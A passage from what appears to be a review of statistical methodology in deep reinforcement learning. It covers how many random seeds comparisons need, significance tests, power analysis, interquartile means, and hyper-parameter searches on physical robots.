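All ten runs came from one program with one configuration, so there was no real difference to find, and the test gave a false positive with a suspiciously extreme p-value. An exact permutation test computes the gap for each of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into a group A and a group B of five each, then counts how many gaps are at least as large as the observed one. The gap is largest when the five best runs are in one group, and swapping the labels gives a second split with the same gap. This test's p-value therefore can't fall below 2/252, or about 0.008, which is five times the reported figure.

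The reported t and p also don't match each other. With five runs per group, a t of −9.09 would give a p of about 0.00002. They don't match because both, like some of Islam and colleagues' other test results, are averages along the training curve, and an average of p-values is not a p-value.

The t of 9 is also too large for ten typical runs. Even sorting ten typical draws from a bell curve into the lowest five and the highest five gives a t of only about 4. Either the runs fell into two tight clusters, or the tests counted each episode as an independent run. The second explanation seems more likely, since Islam and colleagues describe their t-tests on network size as tests on "the sample rollouts", meaning episodes. Episodes from one trained policy resemble each other, so counting them separately makes the evidence look much stronger than ten runs can justify.

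The experiment still shows that two five-run averages of the same algorithm can look like results from different methods. A researcher who had labelled the higher curve as a new algorithm could have published an apparent improvement. But one split on one task can't show how often this happens, and the same procedure on Hopper gave p = 0.18.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah and tested for a difference at the 5% level. A sound test should find one 5% of the time. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which lets the two groups have different spreads, found one slightly more often than that. The bootstrap test, which estimates the uncertainty of the average by resampling the observed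 scores with replacement, found one about 10% of the time.

Colas and colleagues compared five runs of the DDPG code from OpenAI Baselines with five more runs of the same code. Welch's test gave p = 0.031 for the difference, and the bootstrap interval for the gap was 259 to 1,564 points.

A researcher who runs five seeds and applies Welch's test will get a false positive only slightly more often than the test's significance level implies. The risk is much greater when a paper ranks algorithms by their averages without a test. Two identical algorithms almost never get the same average, so one will almost always appear better.

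### How many runs papers used, and which runs they kept

Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind the results in seven well-known papers. The TRPO and DDPG papers used five, as did Duan and colleagues' benchmark. The PPO paper used between three and nine, and a 2017 paper on combining policy gradients with a learned $Q$ function used three. The other two papers reported only their best runs, the top five for A3C and the top two or three for ACKTR.

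Keeping only the best runs raises the average and hides the failures. In Henderson and colleagues' network experiments, default PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah, with a standard error of 323 over five runs. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so the standard deviation was about 722. If the scores follow a bell curve, keeping the best two of five runs raises the score by 0.83 standard deviations on average, which is about 600 points, or 27%, with no change to the algorithm.

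Averaging only the best two runs of every algorithm doesn't make the comparison fair, because this raises the average more when scores vary more between runs. On Hopper, PPO's standard deviation was about 139, so the same selection would add only 115 points. If two algorithms have equal averages across all runs, the selection favours the less reliable one.

Islam and colleagues pointed to code in rllab that automatically searches for the best random seed, as if the seed were a hyper-parameter. Unlike a good learning rate, which may work on a similar task, a lucky seed almost certainly won't carry over.

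### PPO against TRPO with five runs each

Real comparisons between algorithms have the same weakness. In Henderson and colleagues' comparison across tasks, PPO scored 3,043 on HalfCheetah and TRPO scored 1,255, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.067).

They also applied two other tests to the same ten scores, with different results. The bootstrap estimated PPO's advantage at 94%, with an interval from 3% to 169%, which just excludes zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave p = 0.036.

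That last figure probably comes from an approximation meant for larger samples. An exact count over the 252 possible splits gives p = 20/252, or 0.079, for a gap as large as theirs. The same problem affects the cases where the two groups don't overlap, for which their tables give p = 0.004, half the exact minimum. Colas and colleagues advise against this test for a different reason. It can show that two distributions differ but not which algorithm is better.

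The only test that clearly favours PPO is the bootstrap, which Colas and colleagues found unreliable for small samples. Given the size of the gap, PPO was probably better than TRPO on this task with these settings, but five runs of each algorithm are too few to be sure.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The standard way to choose the number of runs is a power analysis. Power is the probability that a test detects a gap that really exists. If each algorithm's scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the true gap is $\Delta$, the number of runs needed per algorithm is approximately

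$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs required.

For PPO on HalfCheetah, $\sigma$ is 722, so by the formula, detecting a 20% gap (440 points) takes 43 runs per algorithm. A 10% gap would take about 169. With five runs per algorithm, the smallest gap the test would detect 80% of the time is about 1,280 points, or 58% of PPO's score. Many published improvements are much smaller.

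The number of runs needed depends heavily on the task, so five seeds may be enough for one task and too few for another. On Hopper, PPO scored 2,790 with a standard deviation of 139, and detecting a 10% gap there takes only about four runs. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is so small.

Henderson and colleagues reached a similar result by simulation. They raised each algorithm's five scores by 25%, resampled the scores many times, and counted how often the increase was statistically significant. On Hopper, it was significant every time for both TRPO and PPO. On HalfCheetah, it was significant in 21% of the simulations for TRPO and 10.5% for PPO. In another 28% of the PPO simulations on HalfCheetah, the test found a significant decrease. A sound test should almost never do that, so these percentages are at best a rough guide.

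Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that adds noise to the actions and one that adds noise to the network weights. Five runs of each gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that if the true gap were the 1,382 points observed, the test would miss it 51% of the time with five runs of each and 19% of the time with ten. When they then trained ten runs of each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the p-value fell to 0.0037.

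The calculation is somewhat optimistic because it assumes a one-sided test, in which the experimenter decides beforehand which algorithm should win. With a two-sided test, the same method gives a miss rate of about 68% for five runs and 31% for ten, and 80% power requires 13 runs. The calculation also treats the observed gap as the true one. Under that assumption, any result right at the significance threshold gives a miss rate of about 50%, so the 51% adds little information beyond the p-value. It is better to choose the smallest gap that would matter and calculate how many runs are needed to detect it.

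The standard deviation is also unreliable, because it usually comes from a small pilot experiment. Five runs tend to underestimate it, sometimes by a lot. In Colas and colleagues' illustration, a researcher who estimates a standard deviation of 0.6 when the true value is 1 would plan for 7 runs instead of the 17 needed. In the PPO example, if the scores follow a bell curve, five runs with a standard deviation of 722 are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 430 to 2,070. Detecting a 20% gap could then take anywhere from 16 to about 350 runs.

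Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives, and a significance level stricter than 5%. They also recommend an even stricter level when a paper makes many comparisons, since each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. The advice is sound, but a pilot of 20 runs is four times the size of most experiments in Henderson and colleagues' list.

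### One algorithm on a hundred seeds

Running many seeds is much easier with an algorithm that needs little compute. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) introduced Augmented Random Search (ARS) in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. The ARS policy is a single matrix that turns the robot's state into torques, with no hidden layers. In each round, ARS makes pairs of copies of the matrix, one with random noise added and one with the same noise subtracted, runs an episode with each copy, and moves the matrix in the directions that earned more reward. ARS searches for policy weights, unlike the random search used for tuning, which tries out hyper-parameter configurations.

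"Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning" first followed common practice by tuning augmented random search (ARS) on three fixed seeds for each task and reporting results on those same seeds. ARS matched or beat published scores for TRPO and PPO on most of the robots. The paper then tested the chosen configurations on 100 new seeds. ARS learned successfully about 70% of the time on every task except Walker2d, where it succeeded only 20% of the time. The three-seed results had hidden this problem. In them, ARS reached its Walker2d target after 24,000 episodes on average, partly because the configuration was the one that did best on those seeds.

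A few random seeds give a poor estimate of an algorithm's success rate. If an algorithm succeeds on 70% of seeds, an experiment with three seeds has a 34% chance of three successes and a 22% chance of at most one. Two teams could therefore test the same algorithm, report their results honestly, and disagree about whether it is reliable.

Some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more training. In others, the robot settled into a poor gait. Mania and colleagues saw simulated humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. When a group of runs includes both gaits like these and good ones, its average return doesn't reflect how any of the robots performed.

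Varying the hyper-parameters of Augmented Random Search (ARS) gave success rates similar to those from varying the seed. The ARS paper concludes that the algorithm is not very sensitive to its hyper-parameters. The same result means that seeds moved the scores about as much as the settings did, so an experimenter who compares configurations on three seeds each may be choosing mostly by luck.

ARS was least sensitive to the seed on HalfCheetah, whereas PPO varied far more there than on Hopper. Results on seed sensitivity therefore don't carry over from one algorithm to another, even on the same task. Mania and colleagues also noted that the paper introducing SAC, a popular algorithm that learns from stored experience, had tested sensitivity to seeds only on HalfCheetah.

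Mania and colleagues could run a hundred seeds because ARS is fast. It took a median of 21 minutes to train the Humanoid on one machine with 48 processors, and they put TRPO's time for the same task at about a day.

### Interval estimates and the interquartile mean

Most researchers don't have the computing power to run a neural-network algorithm a hundred times on every task. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. They asked how to get the most out of the three to ten runs per task that were then usual.

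"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (Agarwal et al., 2021) trained five published algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. Small groups of runs drawn from each hundred showed what a paper with three, five or ten runs might have reported. The usual summary on this benchmark was the median across games of each game's average score, scaled so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1.

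The published medians were often far from the medians from 100 runs. For example, the published numbers ranked the algorithm OTR above DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. Medians from few runs were also biased. For SPR, another of the five algorithms, the median from five runs differed from the median from 100 by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a rival.

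To see how many runs a reliable comparison takes, Agarwal and colleagues compared the algorithm SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a known percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% one. When they left the copy's scores unchanged, the medians of two 100-run experiments could still differ by 20%.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the *interquartile mean* instead of the median or the ordinary mean. It is the average of the scores that remain after pooling all tasks and runs and discarding the lowest and highest quarters. With 10 runs on 26 games there are 260 scores, and the interquartile mean averages the middle 130. A median across 26 games depends on at most two of the games, and zero scores on nearly half of them would leave it unchanged. One game with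 a huge score can dominate the ordinary mean. The interquartile mean avoids both problems and needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* also recommends reporting an interval instead of a single number. Its method, a *stratified bootstrap*, draws as many scores as there are runs from each task separately, with replacement, then computes the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores. Repeating this thousands of times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. In a test against 200 runs of Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), the intervals were about right with ten runs per task but too narrow with three.

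Agarwal and colleagues' result is compatible with Colas and colleagues' advice not to use a bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, because Colas and colleagues bootstrapped a single task. Three scores can be resampled in only ten distinct ways, so the resamples give little information about scores that no run produced. Agarwal and colleagues agree that the method is weak for a few runs on one task, and get their reliability by pooling dozens of tasks. A paper that runs five seeds on HalfCheetah alone can't use their result to justify its interval.

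Agarwal and colleagues then applied these tools to published results. On six simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had reportedly beaten. Most of the methods tested on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, are modifications of PPO. Papers commonly divided each Procgen score by PPO's, which let a few games dominate the average. Agarwal and colleagues instead estimated the probability that one run of the new method beats one run of the old on a randomly chosen game. For many claimed improvements, this probability was only 50 to 70%. For UCB-DrAC, it was 40 to 50% against a method it was supposed to beat.

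A small but real gain on every game could give a probability of only 55% if the runs vary enough, so such a low probability does not prove that an improvement is false. Still, it gives someone who switches to the new method and trains once little reason to expect a better result.

The choice of measure matters as much as the number of runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that the original paper on the algorithm CURL reported results from a protocol based on maximum scores, while the published result for another algorithm, DER, came from the end of training. When DER was scored the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL.

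### What the average leaves out

A drawback of the interquartile mean is that it discards the lowest quarter of the scores, so it does not reflect how bad they are. An algorithm that fails completely in a quarter of its runs can get the same interquartile mean as one that does only slightly worse than usual in that quarter.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks and scored each run by its average return over all of training. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions were consistent with a bell curve. A test on 100 runs detects even mild departures, so that figure alone is not alarming. The more serious cases had two peaks. On the pendulum-swingup task, about 30% of PPO's runs failed and scored close to zero, while the others learned the task. The usual band of one standard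 deviation around the mean did not extend low enough to include the failed runs.

If an algorithm fails on 30% of seeds, there is a 17% chance that five runs will include no failures, and a 34% chance that three runs will include none. Even on walker-stand, a task that PPO generally learned, its runs scored from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000.

Tanaka and Mahmood measured spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a percentage of the possible range of scores. They added TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, two algorithms that learn a model of the task and plan with it. The averages below are for the 21 tasks on which none of the four algorithms did very badly.

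| Algorithm | Environment steps per run | Average distance from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29% |
| SAC | 1 million | 20% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12% |

For comparison, the largest value in their experiments on ordinary supervised learning, such as image classification, was 5%. PPO's spread also depends on its configuration. It narrowed when they normalised the signals inside the networks, a change that did little for SAC. Two papers that both report "PPO" may therefore need different numbers of seeds for equally reliable results.

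Standard errors and confidence intervals for the average shrink as the number of runs grows, so they don't show how much results vary from run to run. They measure how precisely the experimenter knows the average, which is the right thing to report when claiming that one algorithm is better than another on average. An engineer who can train a robot's policy only once needs the percentiles of performance across runs.

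### Current practice

Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but does not show whether it holds for other seeds. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, trained PPO to make a simulated drone hover. Five runs with the same seed produced identical networks and the same final return, 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Rerunning the published seed would confirm that the code works as described but add no evidence about the algorithm's performance.

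The number of runs in recent papers varies widely. Of the 66 computer-security papers that *SoK* covers, 38 do not discuss multiple runs or variance, and only 22 report several runs and analyze the variance. At the upper end, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds per variant, though three of its five variants store their values in a table and take little compute to train. Even when all 50 runs succeed, its 95% interval for the success rate goes down to 92.9%. By the same formula, the interval for five successes in five runs goes down to 57%.

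*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) trained PPO to choose doses in simulated drug trials and compared two learning rates, with five seeds for each. At one learning rate, the share of trials in which the policy picked the correct dose ranged from 0.538 to 0.581 depending on the seed. Given this spread, the paper concluded that neither learning rate was a clear winner, though with only one seed for each it could easily have reported one.

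Seeds matter less in some kinds of training. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports average seed variances between 0.001 and 0.006, on a scale where 1 is perfect success, for agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded data. This is plausible, since an agent that collects no data can't have an unlucky start to its exploration. But a variance of 0.0025 is a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which is large compared with a typical claimed improvement, though small compared with the differences between good and bad configurations.

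Experiments on language models often have to detect improvements of that size. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, recommends 16 seeds per method to establish a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. These figures match the formula above if the standard deviation is about 5 points. According to the guide, this must be the standard deviation between independent training runs of one configuration.

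Runs of that kind are expensive, and three per method is still normal. *DAGent* (2026) trained each version of a language-model research agent with three seeds. The standard deviations for its own agent were below 1.6 points, and its new training method beat the standard one on all three seeds. The small spread is encouraging, but agreement among three seeds is weak evidence by itself, because all three will favour the same method a quarter of the time even if the two methods are equally good.

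## Random search on physical robots: Mahmood et al. 2018

An extra run on a physical robot can take hours and wear out the hardware, while one in a simulator uses only computing time. Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues at the robotics company Kindred nevertheless ran more than 450 experiments, which took over 950 hours of robot time, for *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* (2018). They compared TRPO, PPO, DDPG and Soft Q-learning (Soft-Q). Like DDPG, Soft-Q trains a $Q$ network on stored experience. It explores without added noise because it picks actions at random, with probabilities that grow with their estimated value.

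The study also varied all the main hyper-parameters at once, whereas Islam and Henderson varied them one at a time. It can therefore show settings that work only in combination.

### The robots and the tasks

Mahmood and colleagues used three commercially available robots. The UR5 is an industrial arm with six joints, the Dynamixel MX-64AT is a single motor, and the Create 2 is a hobbyist version of the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

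| Task | Robot | Goal | Steps per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-Reacher-2 | UR5, two joints | move the fingertip to a random target | 150,000 | 3 hours |
| UR-Reacher-6 | UR5, six joints | the same in three dimensions | 200,000 | 4 hours |
| DXL-Reacher | one motor | turn to a target angle | 50,000 | 45 minutes |
| DXL-Tracker | one motor | follow a moving target angle | 150,000 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
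| Create-Mover | Create 2 | drive forward fast without hitting a wall | 40,000 | 2 hours |
| Create-Docker | Create 2 | dock at a charging station | 300,000 | varies |

On UR-Reacher-2, the agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target and earns a bonus of up to 1 per step for being very close. An episode lasts 4 seconds, or 100 steps, so by this formula no return can exceed 100. The best published return is 187, so the published returns must include some multiplier and are useful mainly for comparison with each other. On DXL-Reacher, the reward is minus the distance, so all returns are negative.

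Physical robots add randomness that a seed can't control. To measure it, Mahmood and colleagues trained TRPO four times with the same seed on each of five tasks. The learning curves stayed close on every task except Create-Mover, where the robot's position diverged between runs.

### The search

Mahmood et al. drew 30 random configurations for each algorithm, varying seven hyper-parameters. They ran each configuration once on UR-Reacher-2 and once on DXL-Reacher. These are the ranges for TRPO and PPO on UR-Reacher-2.

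| Setting | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 256 to 8,192 | 256 to 8,192 |
| Step size | KL limit $\delta$, 0.003 to 0.32 | learning rate, 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Value network's learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.01 | not searched separately |
| Minibatch size | none | 8 up to the batch size |
| $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | 0.9 to 0.9997 each | 0.9 to 0.9997 each |
| Hidden layers | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
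| Units per layer | 8 or more | 8 or more |

No network could have more than 100,000 weights. The draws were uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.001 was as likely as one between 0.001 and 0.01. With ordinary uniform draws, 90% of the learning rates would have been above 0.001.

Mahmood et al. sampled $\gamma$ through the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which ranged from 10 steps to about 32 episode lengths. Because this range depended on episode length, a configuration's $\gamma$ changed between tasks to keep its relative position in the range. PPO's best configuration, for example, had a $\gamma$ of 0.968 on UR-Reacher-2 and 0.964 on DXL-Reacher. They adjusted $\lambda$ in the same way and left the other settings unchanged.

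*Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018), an earlier study by the same group, shows why a fixed $\gamma$ can mislead. TRPO learned to control the UR5 with a $\gamma$ of 0.995 chosen on simulated tasks, but its performance fell when the time between actions dropped from 40 milliseconds to 8. This $\gamma$ gives a horizon of 200 steps, which is 8 seconds at 40 milliseconds per action but only 1.6 seconds, less than half an episode, at 8 milliseconds. Leaving $\gamma$ unchanged may therefore have caused some of the drop in performance.

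To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of chance, Mahmood and colleagues picked four of the 30 configurations at random for each algorithm and trained each configuration on both tasks with five new network initializations. They also tested each algorithm's best configuration from UR-Reacher-2 on the four tasks outside the search.

### What the configurations earned

Each run's score is the average return over the whole run. The table summarises the 30 scores for each algorithm, using the figures in the paper's appendix.

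| Algorithm | UR-Reacher-2: best | Median | Middle half | DXL-Reacher: best | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 159 | 60 | 11 to 100 | −15.1 | −20.4 | −23.5 to −17.2 |
| PPO | 177 | 65 | −32 to 112 | −17.5 | −26.9 | −33.0 to −22.6 |
| Soft-Q | 187 | 83 | −21 to 138 | −15.8 | −23.1 | −28.5 to −19.9 |
| DDPG | −5 | −96 | −108 to −88 | −21.9 | −37.7 | −41.4 to −31.4 |

Every algorithm's results ranged from no learning to much better behaviour, though DDPG's best result on UR-Reacher-2 was poor. On that task, PPO's scores ranged from −134 to 177 across hyper-parameter settings, while the best scores of TRPO, PPO and Soft-Q were within 29 points of one another. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that hyper-parameters may make "a much bigger difference than the choice of the algorithm", and for these three algorithms the scores support that conclusion.

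Of the three algorithms that learned well, TRPO had the narrowest interquartile range of scores on both tasks. DDPG's was even narrower on UR-Reacher-2, but only because nearly all of its configurations failed, so its small spread was not an advantage.

The ranking of the algorithms also changed with the task. Soft-Q had the best single score on UR-Reacher-2, followed by PPO and TRPO, while TRPO was best on DXL-Reacher and PPO was third.

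Scores varied less across the five initializations in the reruns than across the 30 configurations, except in one case with DDPG. But the reruns kept the original order of the four configurations in only half of the eight combinations of algorithm and task. The order changed for Soft-Q on both tasks, for TRPO on UR-Reacher-2 and for DDPG on DXL-Reacher. Chance alone would keep four configurations in order one time in 24, so the single runs were informative, but not enough to rank similar configurations.

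### Equal settings are not fair settings

Giving both algorithms the same values for the hyper-parameters they share is a common way to make a comparison look fair. We can test this practice with the data from Mahmood et al. (2018), because the 30 random configurations for each algorithm used the same 30 combinations of batch size, $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and network. The table compares TRPO and PPO for the three best configurations of each on UR-Reacher-2.

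| Batch | Hidden layers | $\gamma$ | $\lambda$ | PPO return (rank) | TRPO return (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64, 64, 64 | 0.968 | 0.999 | 176.6 (1st) | −19.8 (26th) |
| 256 | 16 | 0.999 | 0.982 | 150.3 (2nd) | −10.6 (24th) |
| 512 | 2,048 | 0.994 | 0.902 | 137.9 (3rd) | −54.6 (29th) |
| 4,096 | 64, 64 | 0.968 | 0.999 | 107.5 (10th) | 158.6 (1st) |
| 2,048 | 128 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 136.1 (5th) | 138.6 (2nd) |
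| 8,192 | 64, 64, 64, 64 | 0.974 | 0.996 | 95.6 (11th) | 131.4 (3rd) |

Even when TRPO and PPO run with the same settings, the result of the comparison depends on which algorithm the settings were chosen for. On PPO's five best configurations, PPO averages 148 and TRPO 35, so an experimenter who tuned PPO and reused its settings for TRPO would have concluded that TRPO barely works on this robot. On TRPO's five best, TRPO averages 135 and PPO 121. Across all 30 configurations, TRPO scores higher on 18 and PPO on 12, although PPO has the higher maximum.

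The main reason seems to be batch size. TRPO's eleven best configurations on UR-Reacher-2 all used batches of 2,048 steps or more, while PPO's three best used 256 or 512. A batch of 512 holds about five episodes, from which TRPO takes one policy step. With minibatches of 16 and ten epochs, PPO takes 320 gradient steps on the same batch. Over the whole run at this batch size, PPO takes about 94,000 gradient steps and TRPO takes 293 policy steps.

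High KL limits were a second cause of TRPO's failures. The three failed runs in the table had limits of 0.05 to 0.15, well above the usual 0.01. Ten of TRPO's draws used a batch of 256 or 512. Of these, the five with a limit below 0.02 scored between 11 and 65, and the five with a limit above 0.04 scored between −125 and −11. But with batches of 2,048 or more, six of the seven draws with a limit above 0.04 scored at least 60. This makes sense, because a small batch gives a noisy update direction and a high limit lets TRPO take a large step along it. TRPO might have done better with PPO's batch sizes and a smaller KL limit, although none of its small-batch draws came close to PPO's best.

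PPO's settings also interact. Its four runs with a learning rate of about 0.00002 all used minibatches of 256 or more and scored below −60. The two runs with a rate of about 0.00003 and minibatches of 16 and 32 scored 73 and 119. The slightly higher learning rate and the many more updates that come with smaller minibatches were enough to learn the task.

However, PPO stops working when its batch is too small. Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) reduced the batch to a single step on four simulated tasks in *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers*, and PPO failed completely.

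### Carrying a configuration to another task

If a good configuration for one robot also worked on another, researchers could tune once and reuse the result. Mahmood and colleagues found that a configuration's score on UR-Reacher-2 correlated positively with its score on DXL-Reacher for all four algorithms. The correlation was statistically significant for PPO, Soft-Q and DDPG but not for TRPO. The rank correlation across the 30 configurations was about 0.55 for PPO and 0.19 for TRPO, where 1 means the same order on both tasks and 0 means no relationship.

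The next table follows each algorithm's best UR-Reacher-2 configuration to DXL-Reacher.

| Algorithm | Its return on DXL-Reacher | Rank of 30 | Median configuration | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | −20.5 | tied 16th | −20.4 | −15.1 |
| PPO | −20.3 | 3rd | −26.9 | −17.5 |
| Soft-Q | −21.4 | 12th | −23.1 | −15.8 |
| DDPG | −41.4 | 23rd | −37.7 | −21.9 |

On the motor, PPO performed almost as well with settings tuned on the arm as with settings tuned on the motor itself. For TRPO, using the arm's settings was no better than picking one of the 30 configurations at random. TRPO outperformed PPO when both were tuned on the motor, but the two tied when both used settings from the arm.

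TRPO's four best configurations on DXL-Reacher used batches of 256 or 512, and they had ranked 22nd, 12th, 24th and 19th on UR-Reacher-2. Run length is a likely explanation, since with a batch of 4,096 TRPO makes 36 updates in a run on the arm but only 12 in the shorter run on the motor. The effect is weaker than the top four suggest, though, because batch size made little difference on average on the motor. TRPO's seven configurations with a batch of 512 averaged −20.2 there, and its six with 4,096 averaged −21.2. On the arm, the same two groups averaged 15 and 108, so the larger batch clearly helped.

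Transfer can also fail in the other direction. PPO's two best configurations on the motor, with learning rates of 0.0068 and 0.0032, ranked 24th and 23rd on the arm.

The configurations found on UR-Reacher-2 usually worked on the four tasks outside the search. Mahmood and colleagues used five runs per algorithm on UR-Reacher-6 and DXL-Tracker and four on Create-Mover. TRPO, PPO and Soft-Q improved on all three tasks, and TRPO's final performance was never much worse than the best. DDPG did poorly on the arm and motor tasks, and they did not run it on the Create 2. They ran only TRPO on Create-Docker, in two runs, and the robot often docked successfully.

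These results support Mahmood et al.'s conclusion that a good configuration from one task is a reasonable default for another. They do not show how much retuning would have helped, because Mahmood et al. did not search for settings on those four tasks. On the motor, where they did search, retuning improved TRPO from −20.5 to −15.1.

### One run per configuration

The main weakness of the design is that it ran each configuration only once per task. Part of the best score among 30 single runs is usually luck. To measure how much, Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained the five best TRPO and five best PPO configurations from UR-Reacher-2 ten times each on their own UR5, which took 300 hours.

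| Original rank | TRPO, original run | TRPO, mean of ten | PPO, original run | PPO, mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158.6 | 135.8 | 176.6 | 137.1 |
| 2 | 138.6 | 139.7 | 150.3 | 86.5 |
| 3 | 131.4 | 112.4 | 137.9 | 90.1 |
| 4 | 123.5 | 98.0 | 137.3 | 119.4 |
| 5 | 122.6 | 106.6 | 136.1 | 82.4 |
| Average | 134.9 | 118.5 | 147.6 | 103.1 |

Nine of the ten means fell below the original score, and the ranking of the configurations changed for both algorithms. TRPO's average dropped by 12% and PPO's by 30%, so PPO went from leading by 13 points to trailing by 15. The best configurations of the two algorithms scored about the same, 140 for TRPO and 137 for PPO.

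PPO probably fell further than TRPO because its runs vary more, so picking the luckiest run overstated its performance more. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation between runs of about 14 points for TRPO's top configuration and 33 for PPO's.

Lynnerup and colleagues also estimated the probability of matching each original score, and found it below 5% in 55 of 60 tests. Those tests are too harsh because they compared one original run with the likely spread of a ten-run average, which is about three times narrower than the spread of single runs. PPO's original 176.6 is only about 1.2 standard deviations above the new mean, which is unremarkable for a single run and even less surprising for the best of 30. Lynnerup and colleagues blamed the use of single runs and did not dismiss the original work.

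Some of the drop may have other causes. Kindred could not release its experimental code for legal reasons, so Lynnerup and colleagues had to rebuild the experiment. Their robot lost its connection after every four runs. They also repeated one TRPO run ten times with a single seed, and the last three learning curves differed from the first seven for reasons they never found. Ten such runs in the robot maker's simulator produced similar curves.

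The large effects in Mahmood and colleagues' tables hold despite this problem. The equal-settings gaps for PPO's three best configurations are between 160 and 197 points, several times the run-to-run variation. Differences of 10 or 20 points between configurations, or between the best scores of two algorithms, are not reliable.

### Ranges, code and scripts

The spread of an algorithm's scores depends on the ranges searched. Mahmood et al. varied PPO's learning rate by a factor of 1,000 and TRPO's KL limit by a factor of 100, which changes the length of TRPO's step only tenfold. The search therefore left far more room for poor settings of PPO than of TRPO.

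PPO would have looked less sensitive if its learning rate had been drawn from a narrower range. Nineteen of its 30 draws on UR-Reacher-2 had a learning rate between 0.00003 and 0.003, a tenth to ten times the usual default. Their median score was 96, compared with 65 for all 30, and the middle half of them spanned 87 points, compared with 144. TRPO's middle half spanned 89. The claim that TRPO is less sensitive than PPO therefore depends on how wide a range of learning rates counts as reasonable. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) propose a formal sensitivity score in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, but any such score also depends on which settings are tried.

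The result for DDPG is weak evidence about the algorithm itself. Mahmood and colleagues used the rllab version, which scored less than half as much as the Baselines version on HalfCheetah in Henderson and colleagues' experiments. The 30 random draws for DDPG also had to cover reward multipliers from 0.01 to almost 100, a setting known to matter a great deal for DDPG. The paper also prints some of its search ranges incorrectly, listing batch sizes of 256 to 8,192 for both DDPG and Soft-Q, while the configurations in its tables use 8 to 256.

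Simple hand-written scripts beat the learned policies on most of the tasks, sometimes by a large margin. On the arm, the script called the robot's own command for moving to given joint angles. On the Create 2, it drove forward and turned whenever a front sensor detected a wall. The comparison slightly favoured the scripts on the motor, where Mahmood and colleagues tuned the controller separately for each task and did not limit its current as they did for the learning agents. Learning looked more competitive only on Create-Docker, where the script was the manufacturer's docking routine. A ranking of learning algorithms on these tasks therefore compares methods that an engineer would mostly have no reason to use there.

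### How later robot studies tune

Two years after the Kindred study, *Reinforcement Learning Experiments and Benchmark for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks* (2020) compared TRPO, PPO, DDPG and several other algorithms after tuning each one with 100 short training runs. The tuning was done with Optuna, a program that chooses new settings based on the results of earlier trials.

Some benchmarks fix the hyper-parameters. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), for example, uses one configuration per algorithm across all tasks to keep the comparison fair and standardised. This is transparent and takes little compute, but it favours algorithms whose settings suit most of the tasks. The Kindred data suggest that this could matter considerably, since PPO's best configuration transferred from the arm to the motor almost intact and TRPO's did not.

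*UniLab* (2026), a system for training robots in simulation, starts from one set of PPO defaults and overrides some of them for each task. For a four-legged robot walking on flat ground, it uses a lower learning rate in one physics simulator than in another. The same task can therefore need different settings in different simulators.

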